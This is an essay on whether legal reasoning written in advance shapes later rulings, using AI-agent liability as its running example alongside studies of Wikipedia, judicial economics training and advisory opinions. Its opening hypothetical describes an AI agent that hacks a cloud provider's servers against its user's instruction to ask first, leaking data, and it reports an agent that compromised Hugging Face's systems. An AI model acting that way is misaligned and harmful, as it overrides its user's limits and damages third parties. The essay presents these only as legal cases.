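# Does legal reasoning about AI done in advance shape later court rulings?

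## What advance reasoning is and what a court may do with it

Lawyers, public bodies and scholars often write answers to legal questions that no court has yet decided. Artificial intelligence has raised many such questions, including who should pay when an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision) causes a loss that nobody intended.

Between March and May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, put that question to a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes the invented case on which the group tested its ideas. Alice tells her personal assistant agent, which Company Y provides, to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her personal details, but the cloud provider that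 stores it is down for maintenance. Alice has instructed the agent to ask before taking any high-impact action, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. The agent hacks the cloud provider's servers. The hack causes further downtime, which loses the provider money, and leaks other people's data, some of which identity thieves use.

Under negligence law, the victims would have to show that someone in the chain (the model developer, the maker of the browser tool, Company Y or Alice) owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable type of loss. The group saw problems at each step. Company Y may have been best placed to prevent the hack, but a duty owed to the cloud provider would come close to a duty owed to the whole world. A break-in is also arguably an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove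 fault. In one version, a single party compensates them first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The group worried that this would create liability without clear limits and give everyone else less reason to take care.

Other answers have already been published. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that the law can give legal effect to what an AI agent does without treating the agent as a person. *Acting with AI* (2026) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's work to examine who is acting when a person gives an instruction and a machine chooses how to carry it out. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, issued a legal statement on AI harms in general.

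There is no leading judgment to compare with them, and Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* found no court case directly on point. Courts have ruled on related questions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German decision of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, but that case concerned published words rather than a break-in like the one in Alice's case. Incidents have occurred, but a court can rule on one only if someone sues. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had compromised the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue.

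### Three degrees of advance reasoning

Advance reasoning is legal or ethical analysis written before a court has had to decide the question in a real dispute. The author may be a commission, a professor, a law firm or a judge speaking outside a case. Advance reasoning comes in three degrees, which differ in how much the author has to guess.

Some advance reasoning appears before the technology exists, so the author must guess what the machine will be able to do. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud* starts from a film in which a man with dementia enlists a robot in his burglaries, and asks who is responsible. The article concedes that such a robot is science fiction.

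Other work appears once the technology exists but before it is in wide use. The author can describe the technology but must guess how people will use it and how it will fail. In 2020, for example, the Singapore Academy of Law's law reform committee published a report on civil liability for self-driving cars. IMDA's group drew on that report when it chose to compare negligence with strict liability.

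The remaining degree covers work written when the technology is already in ordinary use but no court has yet decided a case about it. The author has no actual dispute to work from, with evidence and two sides. This stage can last for years. In Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the lawyer David McIlwaine expects AI to be firmly embedded in business practices before the courts consider who is liable for it.

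One document can contain more than one degree of advance reasoning. IMDA's group discussed coding assistants, which companies use every day, alongside agents that deal with other companies' agents, which it mostly expects to see later. A reader deciding how far to trust the analysis therefore has to judge the degree separately for each passage.

### What binds a judge and what may persuade

A court must follow binding authority, such as a statute or a higher court's holding. It may follow persuasive authority, such as a report, an article or a foreign judgment, if it finds the reasoning good. Unless a legislature enacts it, advance reasoning is at most persuasive, so a judge can ignore even an excellent report without making a legal error.

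A judgment binds later courts only through its holding, which is the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle to decide the case. A remark the court did not need to make to decide the case is called an obiter dictum, and it does not bind later courts, however carefully the judge worded it.

*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of the Singapore Court of Appeal, shows how much can depend on this. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted the deals undone, arguing that the other side had known of the mistake, but no human on the other side had been watching. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and upheld the trades. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought it was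 anything but a gross error.

The majority's holding concerns deterministic software, which follows fixed rules, and one doctrine of contract law. Lower courts in Singapore must follow it within those limits. Anything the judges had added about software that makes choices its programmer never contemplated would have been obiter. An English judge may treat the whole decision as persuasive, and may find the minority more persuasive than the majority. As IMDA notes, it is an open question whether the majority's approach applies to AI agents.

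A case of first impression raises a question that no earlier ruling in that legal system has settled. The judge still has to decide it, because courts must rule promptly and cannot always wait for legislatures to act, as the patent scholar Thomas Cotter says in Gelfand's *Coding the Future of Law and Technology*. So the judge reasons by analogy from binding cases, and often the whole dispute is over which analogy to use. Some members of the Singapore group compared a misbehaving agent to the water that burst from a reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the nineteenth-century English case that made landowners strictly liable for the escape of dangerous things. Others were wary of calling an AI agent dangerous in that sense. Persuasive writing is most likely to influence a court on questions like this one, which no binding source settles.

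### Why some courts refuse hypothetical questions

Federal courts in the United States do not give advisory opinions, so the simpler route of asking them a legal question in advance is not available. An advisory opinion is a formal answer to a legal question that a court or official body gives without deciding a dispute between parties. Article III of the Constitution extends federal courts' power to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as requiring a live dispute between opponents.

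The Supreme Court of the United States enforced the bar on advisory opinions in *Carney v. Adams* (2020). The case concerned a Delaware provision that reserved seats on three state courts for members of the two major parties. James Adams, a lawyer, had read a law review article arguing that the state's rules were unconstitutional. He telephoned its author, left the Democratic Party and sued eight days later. While still a Democrat, he had passed over 14 judicial openings for which he was eligible. The Court found that he lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown a concrete, personal and imminent injury, because only his own words suggested that he was ready to apply for a judgeship. It reasoned that accepting those words alone would seriously weaken the bar. The Court therefore did not rule on the article's argument.

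Ripeness is a related rule about timing. A case is not ripe if it depends on future events that may not happen as expected, or at all. Eight days after *Carney*, in *Trump v. New York* (2020), the same court dismissed a challenge to a presidential plan to leave immigrants without lawful status out of the count used to allocate seats in Congress. Nobody yet knew how many people the government could in practice exclude. The majority held only that the claims were "not suitable for adjudication at this time" and gave no view on whether the plan was lawful. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the threatened harm was clear enough and that waiting would cause harmful delay. Both sides accepted that a court may act before harm occurs, but they disagreed about how likely the harm has to be.

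One common reason for refusing to give advisory opinions is that a judge who answers without concrete facts prejudges the issue and may be biased when a real case arrives. Law & Liberty's *Debating Advisory Capacity for Courts* traces this objection to the justices' refusal to advise President Washington in 1793. Burset (2021), in *Advisory Opinions and the Problem of Legal Authority*, offers a different history. English judges had routinely advised the Crown, but in the later eighteenth century judges in England, British-ruled Bengal and the United States turned against the practice because lawyers no longer agreed on how much weight such opinions carried and the judges could not control how later readers would treat them. If Burset is right, the judges feared that their advance reasoning would have too much influence.

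Many American state supreme courts issue advisory opinions, according to UMKC's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*, so the federal rule against them is a choice about the judicial role, not something legal reasoning requires. The rule limits what a federal court may decide, but its judges may still read whatever they like and give hints about future cases. SCOTUSblog's *Court throws out challenge to Delaware rules on bipartisanship in judiciary* reports that in *Carney* Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately to set out considerations for the next such challenge, which she thought likely to come.

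### How advance reasoning can reach a ruling

Uptake is the use of advance reasoning in a later ruling, whether or not the ruling cites it. It can happen by five routes.

In the direct route, the judge finds the text or gets it from a party's lawyer, and uses it to decide the case.

Advance reasoning becomes binding on courts when a legislature enacts it. Statutes already answer parts of the AI agent question, whatever writing influenced them. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective software without proof of fault. Judges will have to apply such rules even if they find the arguments for them weak. They will also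 have to interpret them, because the California law still lets a defendant argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

Advance reasoning can also reach a court through a party's argument, without its author's name. Gervais and Nay's paper is dated 26 May 2026. By 24 July, four lawyers at the American firm Jones Walker were presenting it as a framework for civil liability in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). A litigator who adopts that framework need not mention the paper, in which case the judge sees it only as part of the claimant's case. Sometimes the writing also prompts someone to sue, as it did in *Carney*.

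Advance reasoning can also influence rulings less visibly, through professional standards. In negligence cases, courts measure a defendant's conduct against reasonable care, which someone has to define. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that negligence is hard to show while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Guidance written now may become the practice that a court later expects of every competent developer. The court would then be applying an old legal rule with content supplied by the advance reasoning.

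The slowest route is the training of judges and lawyers. Gelfand reports that William McGeveran, dean of the University of Minnesota's law school, assigns his privacy students an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis every semester. Dozens of law schools use McGeveran's own casebook. A student who becomes a judge decades later may still divide up a problem the way an article did, without remembering where the approach came from.

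### Two rival theses

The discard thesis holds that a court facing an actual dispute works from the evidence, the parties' conduct and the binding authorities, and would have reached the same result for the same reasons if nobody had written anything beforehand. The argument for it is that real facts decide cases, and anyone reasoning in advance has to assume facts that a trial would establish. IMDA's group assumed that the cloud provider had taken industry-standard security measures and that the browser tool had worked correctly. In a real lawsuit over Alice's agent, the lawyers might spend most of their time on those two points.

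According to the category thesis, advance reasoning supplies the categories judges use. On this view, a court may reject every conclusion in a report and still get from it the list of possible defendants, the division of duties among them, or the analogy the court finds natural. Without the report, the judge would have organised the problem differently and might have reached a different decision in a close case.

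The category thesis holds only if the categories come from the advance work. Negligence and strict liability are far older than AI, so a judge who sorts a claim under those headings may not have been influenced by anyone who did the same in 2026. A scheme that gives model developers, system providers and users different duties according to what each controls would be better evidence, if a court adopted it and older cases did not already contain it. Suppose a judge rejects a report's recommendation but uses its division of the issues. Under the category thesis, that use is the influence. A defender of the discard thesis would call it a convenience of presentation, and would have to show that the judge would have reasoned the same way without it.

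## How to tell influence from mere citation

Choosing between the discard thesis and the category thesis requires knowing when earlier writing changed a ruling. Counting citations can overestimate or underestimate that influence, because judges sometimes cite work that made no difference to them and sometimes use work they never cite.

Advance reasoning influenced a ruling if, without it, the court would have reached a different result or reasoned differently. This counterfactual test covers reasoning as well as results because later courts follow a holding and rarely care who won. An article might not change who wins but still lead the judge to decide the case on a broad ground instead of a narrow one.

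Suppose that in 2028 a judge makes Company Y pay for the hack by Alice's agent because Company Y controlled the agent's permissions, and that a 2026 article had proposed this rule. If the judge was leaning towards another rule until she read the article, the article influenced the ruling.

The same match between article and judgment could arise in other ways. The judge may have worked out the rule from binding cases, and a clerk may then have added the article in a footnote. That is a decorative citation, because only the footnote depends on the article. Or the claimant's lawyer may have taken the rule from the article and argued it without naming the source, which would make the article an uncited influence. Or the judge and the author may have reached the same rule independently from the same old cases. This is common in law, because lawyers share training and precedents. For example, any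 lawyer who remembers *Rylands v Fletcher* might think of it when an AI agent gets out of control.

Influence is harder to identify when several people publish the same argument at about the same time, as often happens. If any one of their articles had not existed, the judge would have found another, so no single article made a difference. A better question in such cases is whether the judge would have reasoned the same way if none of the articles had existed.

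### Survivorship bias

Finding a famous ruling's ideas in an earlier article is weak evidence that the article influenced the court. People who believe that scholarship shapes the law often rely on this method, but lawyers write so much that almost any ruling has some earlier article on its side. The method is also prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Law teachers keep assigning the article whose rule a court adopted, but not the articles that recommended a different rule or addressed disputes that never arose.

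If 200 articles on liability for AI agents recommend ten different rules, with 20 articles supporting each, then whichever of the ten a court later picks, 20 articles will have recommended it, even if the judge read none of them. A historian could then present any of those 20 as the source of the court's rule.

To avoid counting only the successes, researchers can list the advance work before looking at the rulings, then count both successes and failures. Researchers have done something like this for law commissions by counting how often courts cite their reports. Even a complete list does not show what the courts would have done without the work. Finding that out requires comparing two similar sets of writing, only one of which the courts can see.

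### The Irish Wikipedia experiment

Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues created two such sets in *Trial by Internet*, a book chapter that circulated as a preprint in 2022. They ran an experiment to test whether Wikipedia articles about past cases affect what Irish judges write. They chose Ireland because its courts work much like other common-law courts and only nine of its Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles in early 2019. More than 3,300 US Supreme Court decisions had articles by 2021, which would have left only minor cases to write about.

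The researchers paired Irish Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2017 that came from the same year and area of law and had similar numbers of citations in later judgments and similar press coverage. Law students and staff at Maynooth University then wrote 154 new articles, each summarising one decision, with a single student writing both articles in a pair. The researchers randomly chose one article from each pair to publish on Wikipedia and left the other unpublished. In MIT News, Thompson compared this step to a coin flip and said it allows the team to speak of cause and effect. The 77 unpublished articles represent the forgotten writing that survivorship bias leaves out.

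Searching for a case's name on Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo almost always returned its Wikipedia article first, if one had been published. The researchers then compared the change in citations of the 77 cases whose articles were published with the change for the 77 whose articles were not. This method, called difference in differences, removes any gap that already existed between the groups and any shift that affected both alike, such as the fall in court business during the pandemic.

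Before publication, judges cited the cases in the published group 4.8% less often than those in the other group. Afterwards, they cited them 17.0% more often. The chapter's estimate of the effect is the sum of these two figures, 21.8%, which corresponds to 0.064 extra citations per case per month.

Thompson, Luo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in a journal article, *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024), and got noticeably different numbers. The last two rows of the table give the probability of a result at least this large if the articles had no effect.

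| | Book chapter | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Extra citations per case per month, all courts | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Rise over the earlier level, all courts | 21.8% | 23% |
| Extra citations per case per month, High Court | 0.050 | 0.129 |
| Probability by chance, all courts | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| Probability by chance, High Court | 2.1% | under 0.1% |

The two percentages for all courts are closer to each other than the monthly figures are because the baselines differ. The journal article compares the increase with the 0.52 citations a month that an average case received in the year before publication, while the chapter's figures imply a baseline of about 0.29. The journal's result for all courts is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but its High Court result is much stronger.

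At the chapter's rate of 0.064 extra citations per article per month, 77 articles would produce about 59 extra citations a year. At the journal's rate, they would produce about 113. Both figures are projections, because 66 of the 77 articles did not go online until May 2020 and the journal's data stop at the end of that year. The articles were online for a combined 658 full months, so the journal's estimate implies about 80 extra citations by the end of 2020. The sampled cases received more than 7,200 citations over the whole observation period.

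Almost the entire effect came from the High Court, where most serious Irish cases begin. Neither version of the study found a measurable effect on the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The researchers had predicted this difference, on the theory that hurried judges take shortcuts. Between January 2019 and January 2021, the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the appeal courts. High Court judges also hear witnesses and establish the facts. The pattern fits the theory, but workload is not the only difference between the courts, and the experiment did not vary it.

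### Did the judges read the articles?

The citations might have risen because judges read Wikipedia themselves or because they responded to lawyers who did. The chapter tries to separate these explanations by sorting citations into positive, negative and neutral. A citation is positive if the judge relies on the earlier case, and negative if the judge declines to follow it or explains why it does not apply. If only the lawyers were reading Wikipedia, both sides would bring more of the cases with Wikipedia articles into court. The judge would then have to follow some and reject others, so positive and negative citations should both increase. A judge looking for support on Wikipedia while writing the judgment would add only positive citations.

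Positive citations increased by 0.023 per case per month, and negative citations showed no detectable change. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their assistants were consulting Wikipedia themselves. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test compares raw numbers and does not rule out that both kinds grew by the same percentage. Since 12% of all the citations were positive and only 2% were negative, equal percentage growth would still have produced six times as many new positive citations. In the chapter, the rise in neutral citations, the remaining 86%, could not be distinguished from chance, though the journal version reports a clear rise in the High Court.

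The wording of the judgments is better evidence that the articles mattered. The researchers turned each document into a list of word frequencies, gave less weight to words that appear everywhere, and measured how closely each judgment matched the article about the case it cited. They could do this for both groups of cases because they had articles for both. Judgments that cited the published cases moved closer to the students' text. In the journal version the shift was small, about 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical word patterns, and it remained when the researchers removed all direct quotations from the articles. Some judgments therefore seem to reflect the way a student explained a case as well as the words of the case itself.

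The chapter compares two models of judging. In the "legal model", judges decide most cases by their own expert reading of the legal sources, so a Wikipedia article should make no difference. In the "moot court model", a judge acts more like the judge of a student mooting competition. She focuses on the two sides' arguments, cares less whether they have described the precedents accurately, and uses whatever description is available when she writes up the result. The chapter concludes that the moot court model describes a systematic feature of how Irish judges decide cases at first instance.

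That conclusion goes further than the data, because a judge could find a case through Wikipedia, read the full decision, and still keep a phrase from the summary. In the journal version, Thompson and colleagues say more cautiously that at least some of the effect probably came directly through judges or their staff. They concede that they could not obtain the lawyers' court filings, which would be the best evidence. They also found that cases whose articles had more page views were cited more, but they did not assign page views at random, and an important case may attract both.

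The Next Web (2022) reported a reservation from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that volunteer editors would probably have improved the students' articles after publication. This matters for the quality of what judges read, but it does little to weaken the causal finding. The researchers monitored the articles and saw only minor changes to wording and format.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about advance reasoning. First, it measured citations and wording, not who won. The chapter describes a hypothetical judge who has already formed a preliminary view for the defendant and turns to Wikipedia only to complete her opinion, so the article changes her reasons but not the result. Second, the articles described decisions that already bound the High Court. They made binding authority easier to find and offered wording for it, whereas a paper on AI agents offers an answer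 where no binding authority exists. The experiment therefore supports a modest part of the category thesis, that a convenient summary can affect how a busy judge frames a point. It doesn't estimate how often a judge would adopt a new rule from a persuasive source.

### Economics training for federal judges

Evidence that outside ideas can change results comes from a course for American judges. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to sitting judges in two-week courses, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. The teaching drew on law and economics, a school of thought that analyses legal rules by the costs and incentives they create. One of its standard ideas is that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. For example, failing to make a $500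 repair is negligent if the repair would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, because the expected loss is $1,000. This formula is a general way of organising disputes and was not devised for a particular pending dispute over software or pollution. According to the category thesis, advance work supplies general methods of this kind.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measured the course's effect on the judges' work. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2026; the figures here come from the October 2024 manuscript. The study compared how each judge changed after the course with colleagues who attended in other years. Comparing attenders with judges who never attended would have been misleading, because judges chose whether to apply. The organisers admitted applicants in order of application, and from 1977 until the late 1980s there were more applicants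 than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the trained judges are unlikely to have simply received different cases.

The data cover about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. The researchers measured economic language with software that maps words so that related meanings lie close together, then calculated how near each opinion lay to a list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". After attending the course, appeal judges moved towards this vocabulary by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions ordinarily vary), and by about 0.5 in the years before 1987, when the ideas were newer. They did not use more statistical terms, and their opinions did not become more like law journal articles in general. The judges seem to have taken concepts from the course, but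 not its quantitative methods or an academic style.

Trained appeal judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, whose regulation the law and economics movement had criticised. Trained trial judges became about 6 points more likely to impose a prison sentence, and their sentences grew about 20% longer. The increase in imprisonment was 8 points for non-drug crimes. For drug crimes it was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which fits the course's content, since the economist Milton Friedman argued in his lectures there for legalising drugs.

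Two weeks of economics altered judges' votes, which Ash and colleagues point out would not have happened if judges only applied binding authority or only followed the party of the president who appointed them. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the discard thesis. They also show how large uncited influence can be. A judge who has absorbed a cost-benefit way of thinking need not cite an economist, so counting citations would miss most of the effect.

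The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. In three of their four main analyses, judges' votes on agencies were already shifting before the course, so some judges may have enrolled because their views were changing, though this pattern disappears in several alternative analyses. The results on language and on agency votes do not hold when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of to each judge in each year. Because the comparison judges also attended at some point, the study measures effects only over the first few years and cannot show how the course would affect judges who would never have attended.

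It is also uncertain how much of the effect came from the ideas. The judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel with their families and eminent economists, and the organisers kept in touch afterwards, sending reading and invitations. After attending, judges appointed by Republican presidents became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. A report sent by post has none of these advantages, so the course's effect is probably near the upper end of how much outside reasoning can influence sitting judges.

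Averages can't show whether the course changed the vote in a single case. Ash and colleagues illustrate the course's reach with a 1993 appeal, *Matter of Bell Petroleum Services*, in which Judge E. Grady Jolly rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to build an alternative water supply after groundwater contamination. Jolly had attended the course and praised it for giving his decisions a sound theoretical structure. But a rise of 16 points means that, on balance, about 16 votes in every 100 came out differently, and nobody can tell whether the vote in *Bell* was one of them.

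### Counting citations of scholarship

Most evidence on whether scholarship influences courts consists of citation counts with no comparison group. Much of the American debate on the question goes back to Chief Justice John Roberts, who complained at a judicial conference in 2011 that law reviews were of little help to practising lawyers. As an example of a typical article, he invented one about Immanuel Kant's influence on the law of evidence in eighteenth-century Bulgaria. In 2015 the law professor Orin Kerr published a short article on that subject, which concluded that Kant had in all likelihood had no influence there.

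In a 2011 study of the federal appeals courts, David Schwartz and Lee Petherbridge found that judges had come to cite legal scholarship more often over the previous six decades. In 2012 they reported that the Supreme Court had cited scholarship in about a third of its decisions over a similar period, and more often in important or difficult cases. Scholarship has the most room to persuade in those cases, but a judge who has already decided also has the most reason to look for support in them. The counts refute the idea that judges ignore law reviews. But Roberts had complained that the articles were not useful, and the counts can't settle that because they include citations that had no influence on the ruling.

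Scholars can also address a court directly through an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Feldman's *How academic briefs shape Supreme Court decisions* collects 103 briefs by scholars that the justices cited between the 2015–16 and 2024–25 terms. More than 2,300 scholars signed them. The citations cluster in a few prominent disputes. The justices cited six of the briefs, with 838 signatures in total, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. They cited no more than four in any other case. Of the 103 briefs, seven came from economists and seven from historians or people in related disciplines.

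*Dobbs* shows why citation counts are hard to interpret. Feldman (2026), in *The Rise of Scholars' Amicus Briefs*, describes how Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion used historians' work to show that at least 26 of the 37 states had made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy by 1868. The figure matters to the opinion's argument, which treats the practice of that period as a measure of what the Constitution protects. But if no historian had filed a brief, Alito might have found the figure elsewhere and reached the same result with the same argument. Feldman concludes that researchers know the justices are citing scholars more often but know much less about whether the citations reflect persuasion or justification.

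The collection also contains only briefs that the justices cited. Without knowing how many scholarly briefs the justices didn't cite, nobody can calculate a success rate. Even with a full count, briefs on the winning side could look influential without having persuaded anyone, because scholars may choose cases where they expect a receptive court.

### A test for later examples

Courts usually won't let researchers randomise what judges read, so the evidence for most claims of influence has to come from judgments, court filings, dates and comparisons between courts. This evidence can be organised around four questions.

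1. Was the work available? The author must have finished it before the ruling, and there must be some plausible way for it to have reached the judge, a lawyer in the case or the legislature. A report that nobody involved could have seen cannot have influenced them.

2. Was it used? A citation is good evidence of use. So is a lawyer's brief that repeats the work's argument, or a judgment that adopts its unusual terms, its particular list of factors or one of its mistakes. Agreement on a rule that any competent lawyer might have proposed is weak evidence.

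3. Did it do work in the reasoning? One can strike out the passage that draws on the advance work and see whether the judgment still supports its conclusion. If it does, the citation may be decorative. Work that supplied the legal test or the decisive analogy will leave a gap.

4. What would have happened otherwise? The best substitutes for an experiment are courts that faced the same question without the work, earlier rulings by the same judge, and the arguments the parties would have made anyway. If other courts reached the same answer from older cases alone, independent agreement is the likelier explanation.

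A test for influence needs to ask whether the court used a paper's reasoning, as well as what would have happened without the paper. Without the law review article that prompted *Carney v. Adams*, there might have been no lawsuit and so no ruling, but the article's argument played no part in the court's reasons.

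## Advisory opinions from courts and regulators

Federal courts in the United States will not answer a legal question in the abstract, but many courts and regulators elsewhere will. Judges usually read written arguments and hold a hearing before giving an advisory opinion. Regulators publish opinions on the laws they enforce. For example, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national privacy regulators, issues opinions on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Companies can learn from these opinions how regulators are likely to act, although the courts make the final decision on what the law means.

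A court that answers an open legal question offers an argument, as a professor would, but also a forecast of how it would rule. The same judges may later hear the real case and would have to explain a change of mind. An opinion from a higher court is nearly as good a forecast, since it can later correct the court deciding the case.

When a court later agrees with its own advisory opinion, it is hard to tell whether the opinion influenced the ruling. The judges may have felt committed to it, or they may still think the same thing. A different court adopting the reasoning is better evidence of influence, especially in a binding ruling.

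### Deep-sea mining

In 2008 the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored a company that wanted to explore the international seabed for polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in metals. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can do this only if a state sponsors it. Nauru feared that it might owe more than it could pay if the company damaged the ocean. It argued that a state sponsoring seabed mining could lose more than it already has, a risk it generally doesn't face when mining its own land.

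Nauru proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what states are responsible for when they sponsor seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the international seabed, made the request but replaced Nauru's specific questions with three more abstract ones. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) reports that twelve states sent written arguments and nine asked to speak at the hearing. The judges therefore heard from governments with different interests. Nobody could present evidence of a mining accident, because commercial mining had not begun.

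The Convention gives a sponsoring state the "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, which requires the state to use adequate means and make its best possible efforts, including passing and enforcing suitable laws. A state that does so is not liable if the company breaks the rules anyway, though a strict reading of the words could have made it liable for every breach.

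The Chamber then made the duty stricter in two ways. The care required changes with scientific knowledge and rises with the danger of the activity, so mining requires more than exploration. A state must also act on plausible signs of risk before the scientific evidence is sufficient. The Authority's regulations already required this precaution for two types of mineral, and the Chamber held that it is part of the general duty even where those regulations do not apply.

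Much of this was older law. The Chamber quoted a 2010 International Court of Justice judgment about pulp mills on the River Uruguay and a 2001 text by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Commission's text was itself legal reasoning done in advance. The Chamber's more distinctive contribution was to tie precaution to due diligence and apply both to states that sponsor private companies.

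The American Society of International Law noted that the opinion was the Tribunal's first completely unanimous ruling in a case referred to it. The International Seabed Authority's assembly took note of the opinion "with appreciation", but this did not commit any state to anything. Courts' later use of the opinion is better evidence of its influence.

In 2015 the full Tribunal gave an advisory opinion on illegal fishing off West Africa. It cited the Chamber's reasoning and applied the same standard to states whose flags fishing boats fly. A year later, arbitrators deciding the Philippines' case against China relied on the fishing opinion. They held that a state must exercise due diligence to stop its boats from fishing unlawfully in another state's waters, and that China had failed to do so. Through the fishing opinion, the Chamber's reasoning about mines that did not exist had helped shape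 a binding award.

The two advisory opinions probably did not change who won. Chinese government ships had accompanied the fishing boats, so China would have struggled under almost any standard of care, and the arbitrators could have taken the due diligence standard from the pulp mills judgment. The opinions did give them a ready explanation of how that standard applies to private actors at sea.

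### The climate opinions

In May 2024, answering a request from a group of small island states about climate change, ITLOS held that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. It again described the duty as one of due diligence, relied on the 2011 opinion to define that term, and called the standard stringent because the possible harm is serious and irreversible. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, answering the UN General Assembly, also found a stringent duty of due diligence and drew on the ITLOS opinion.

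The Chamber's standard, which rises with risk, was useful here because the 2011 judges had not limited it to mining. But in three of the four steps from seabed mining to climate change, one advisory opinion simply cited another. Only the China award applied the reasoning to a state that could lose the case, so a lawyer who lists all four steps can make the rule look better tested than it is.

National courts may treat both climate opinions as persuasive, and how much weight they give them depends partly on how their constitutions treat international law. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments do bind states, cited the International Court's opinion in an October 2025 ruling on Norwegian oil exploration. It held, with support from the climate opinions, that a state must assess the emissions from oil production before approving it, including those from burning the oil abroad. The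 court found no violation because Norway could still make that assessment at a later stage.

### Surrogacy in France

Sometimes a court asks for an opinion because it has a real case to decide. Under a protocol in force since 2018, the highest national courts can ask the European Court of Human Rights for non-binding opinions. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, sent the first request. It concerned the Mennesson twins, who were conceived with Mr Mennesson's sperm and a donor's egg and born to a surrogate mother in California in 2000. French law does not recognise surrogacy agreements, and the authorities had refused to accept the twins' American birth certificates.

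In 2014 the European Court had ruled that France violated the children's rights by denying them a legal tie to their biological father. It left open the position of the intended mother, who had no genetic link to them. In its April 2019 opinion, the Court said that national law must offer some way to recognise her as a parent. France did not have to accept the foreign birth certificate, and adoption would be enough if the procedure was quick and effective.

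That October, the Cour de cassation let the certificates stand. Adoption was available in principle, but the family had been in litigation for more than 15 years, and the judges found that another procedure would not meet the European Court's requirement of speed and effectiveness. The ruling passes the test of striking out the borrowed passage, because without that requirement the French court could have told the mother to adopt. The French court also had a strong reason to follow the advice, since the European Court could otherwise have ruled against France in a binding judgment.

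In December 2019 the Cour de cassation went further than the opinion required and accepted foreign certificates more generally, including one that named two fathers. Parliament narrowed that approach in 2021 by requiring officials to judge the facts on a foreign certificate under French law. The European Court used its own opinion in *D v. France* (2020), where it found no violation because the mother could adopt. The opinion that had helped the family in the Mennesson case therefore helped the state in this one.

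### Two Canadian references

In Canada, a government can ask a court whether a law is constitutional before anyone has broken it or sued under it. Canadians call the question a reference. The answer is formally advisory, but governments treat it as binding.

Quebec used this procedure to challenge parts of Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004, which banned some practices, such as human cloning, and set up a licensing system for others. Parliament can make criminal law, but the provinces regulate most health care. In 2010 four judges of the Supreme Court of Canada would have upheld every provision that Quebec challenged, and four would have struck them all down. Justice Thomas Cromwell cast the deciding vote, upholding some provisions but finding most of the licensing system unconstitutional. Parliament repealed the unconstitutional provisions in 2012. No later court had to interpret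 them, so the opinion's main effect would not show up in a count of later rulings.

The 2010 opinion was less useful as guidance for the next biotechnology law. In 2017 Parliament made it a crime to require a genetic test as a condition of a contract, and Quebec again referred the law's validity to the courts. The federal Attorney General agreed with Quebec that the law was invalid, so others had to defend it. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. The judges discussed the 2010 reasons at length but found no majority view in them on how serious a harm must be before Parliament may use criminal law. The five judges in the 2020 majority divided three to two on their reasons, so the rule for later laws remained in dispute.

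### Advocates general at the EU Court

In many cases before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an advocate general publishes a reasoned opinion advising the judges how to decide. The advocate general is a member of the Court but does not vote, and the judges need not follow the opinion. Hundreds of these opinions exist, so researchers can look for patterns in how the judges respond to them.

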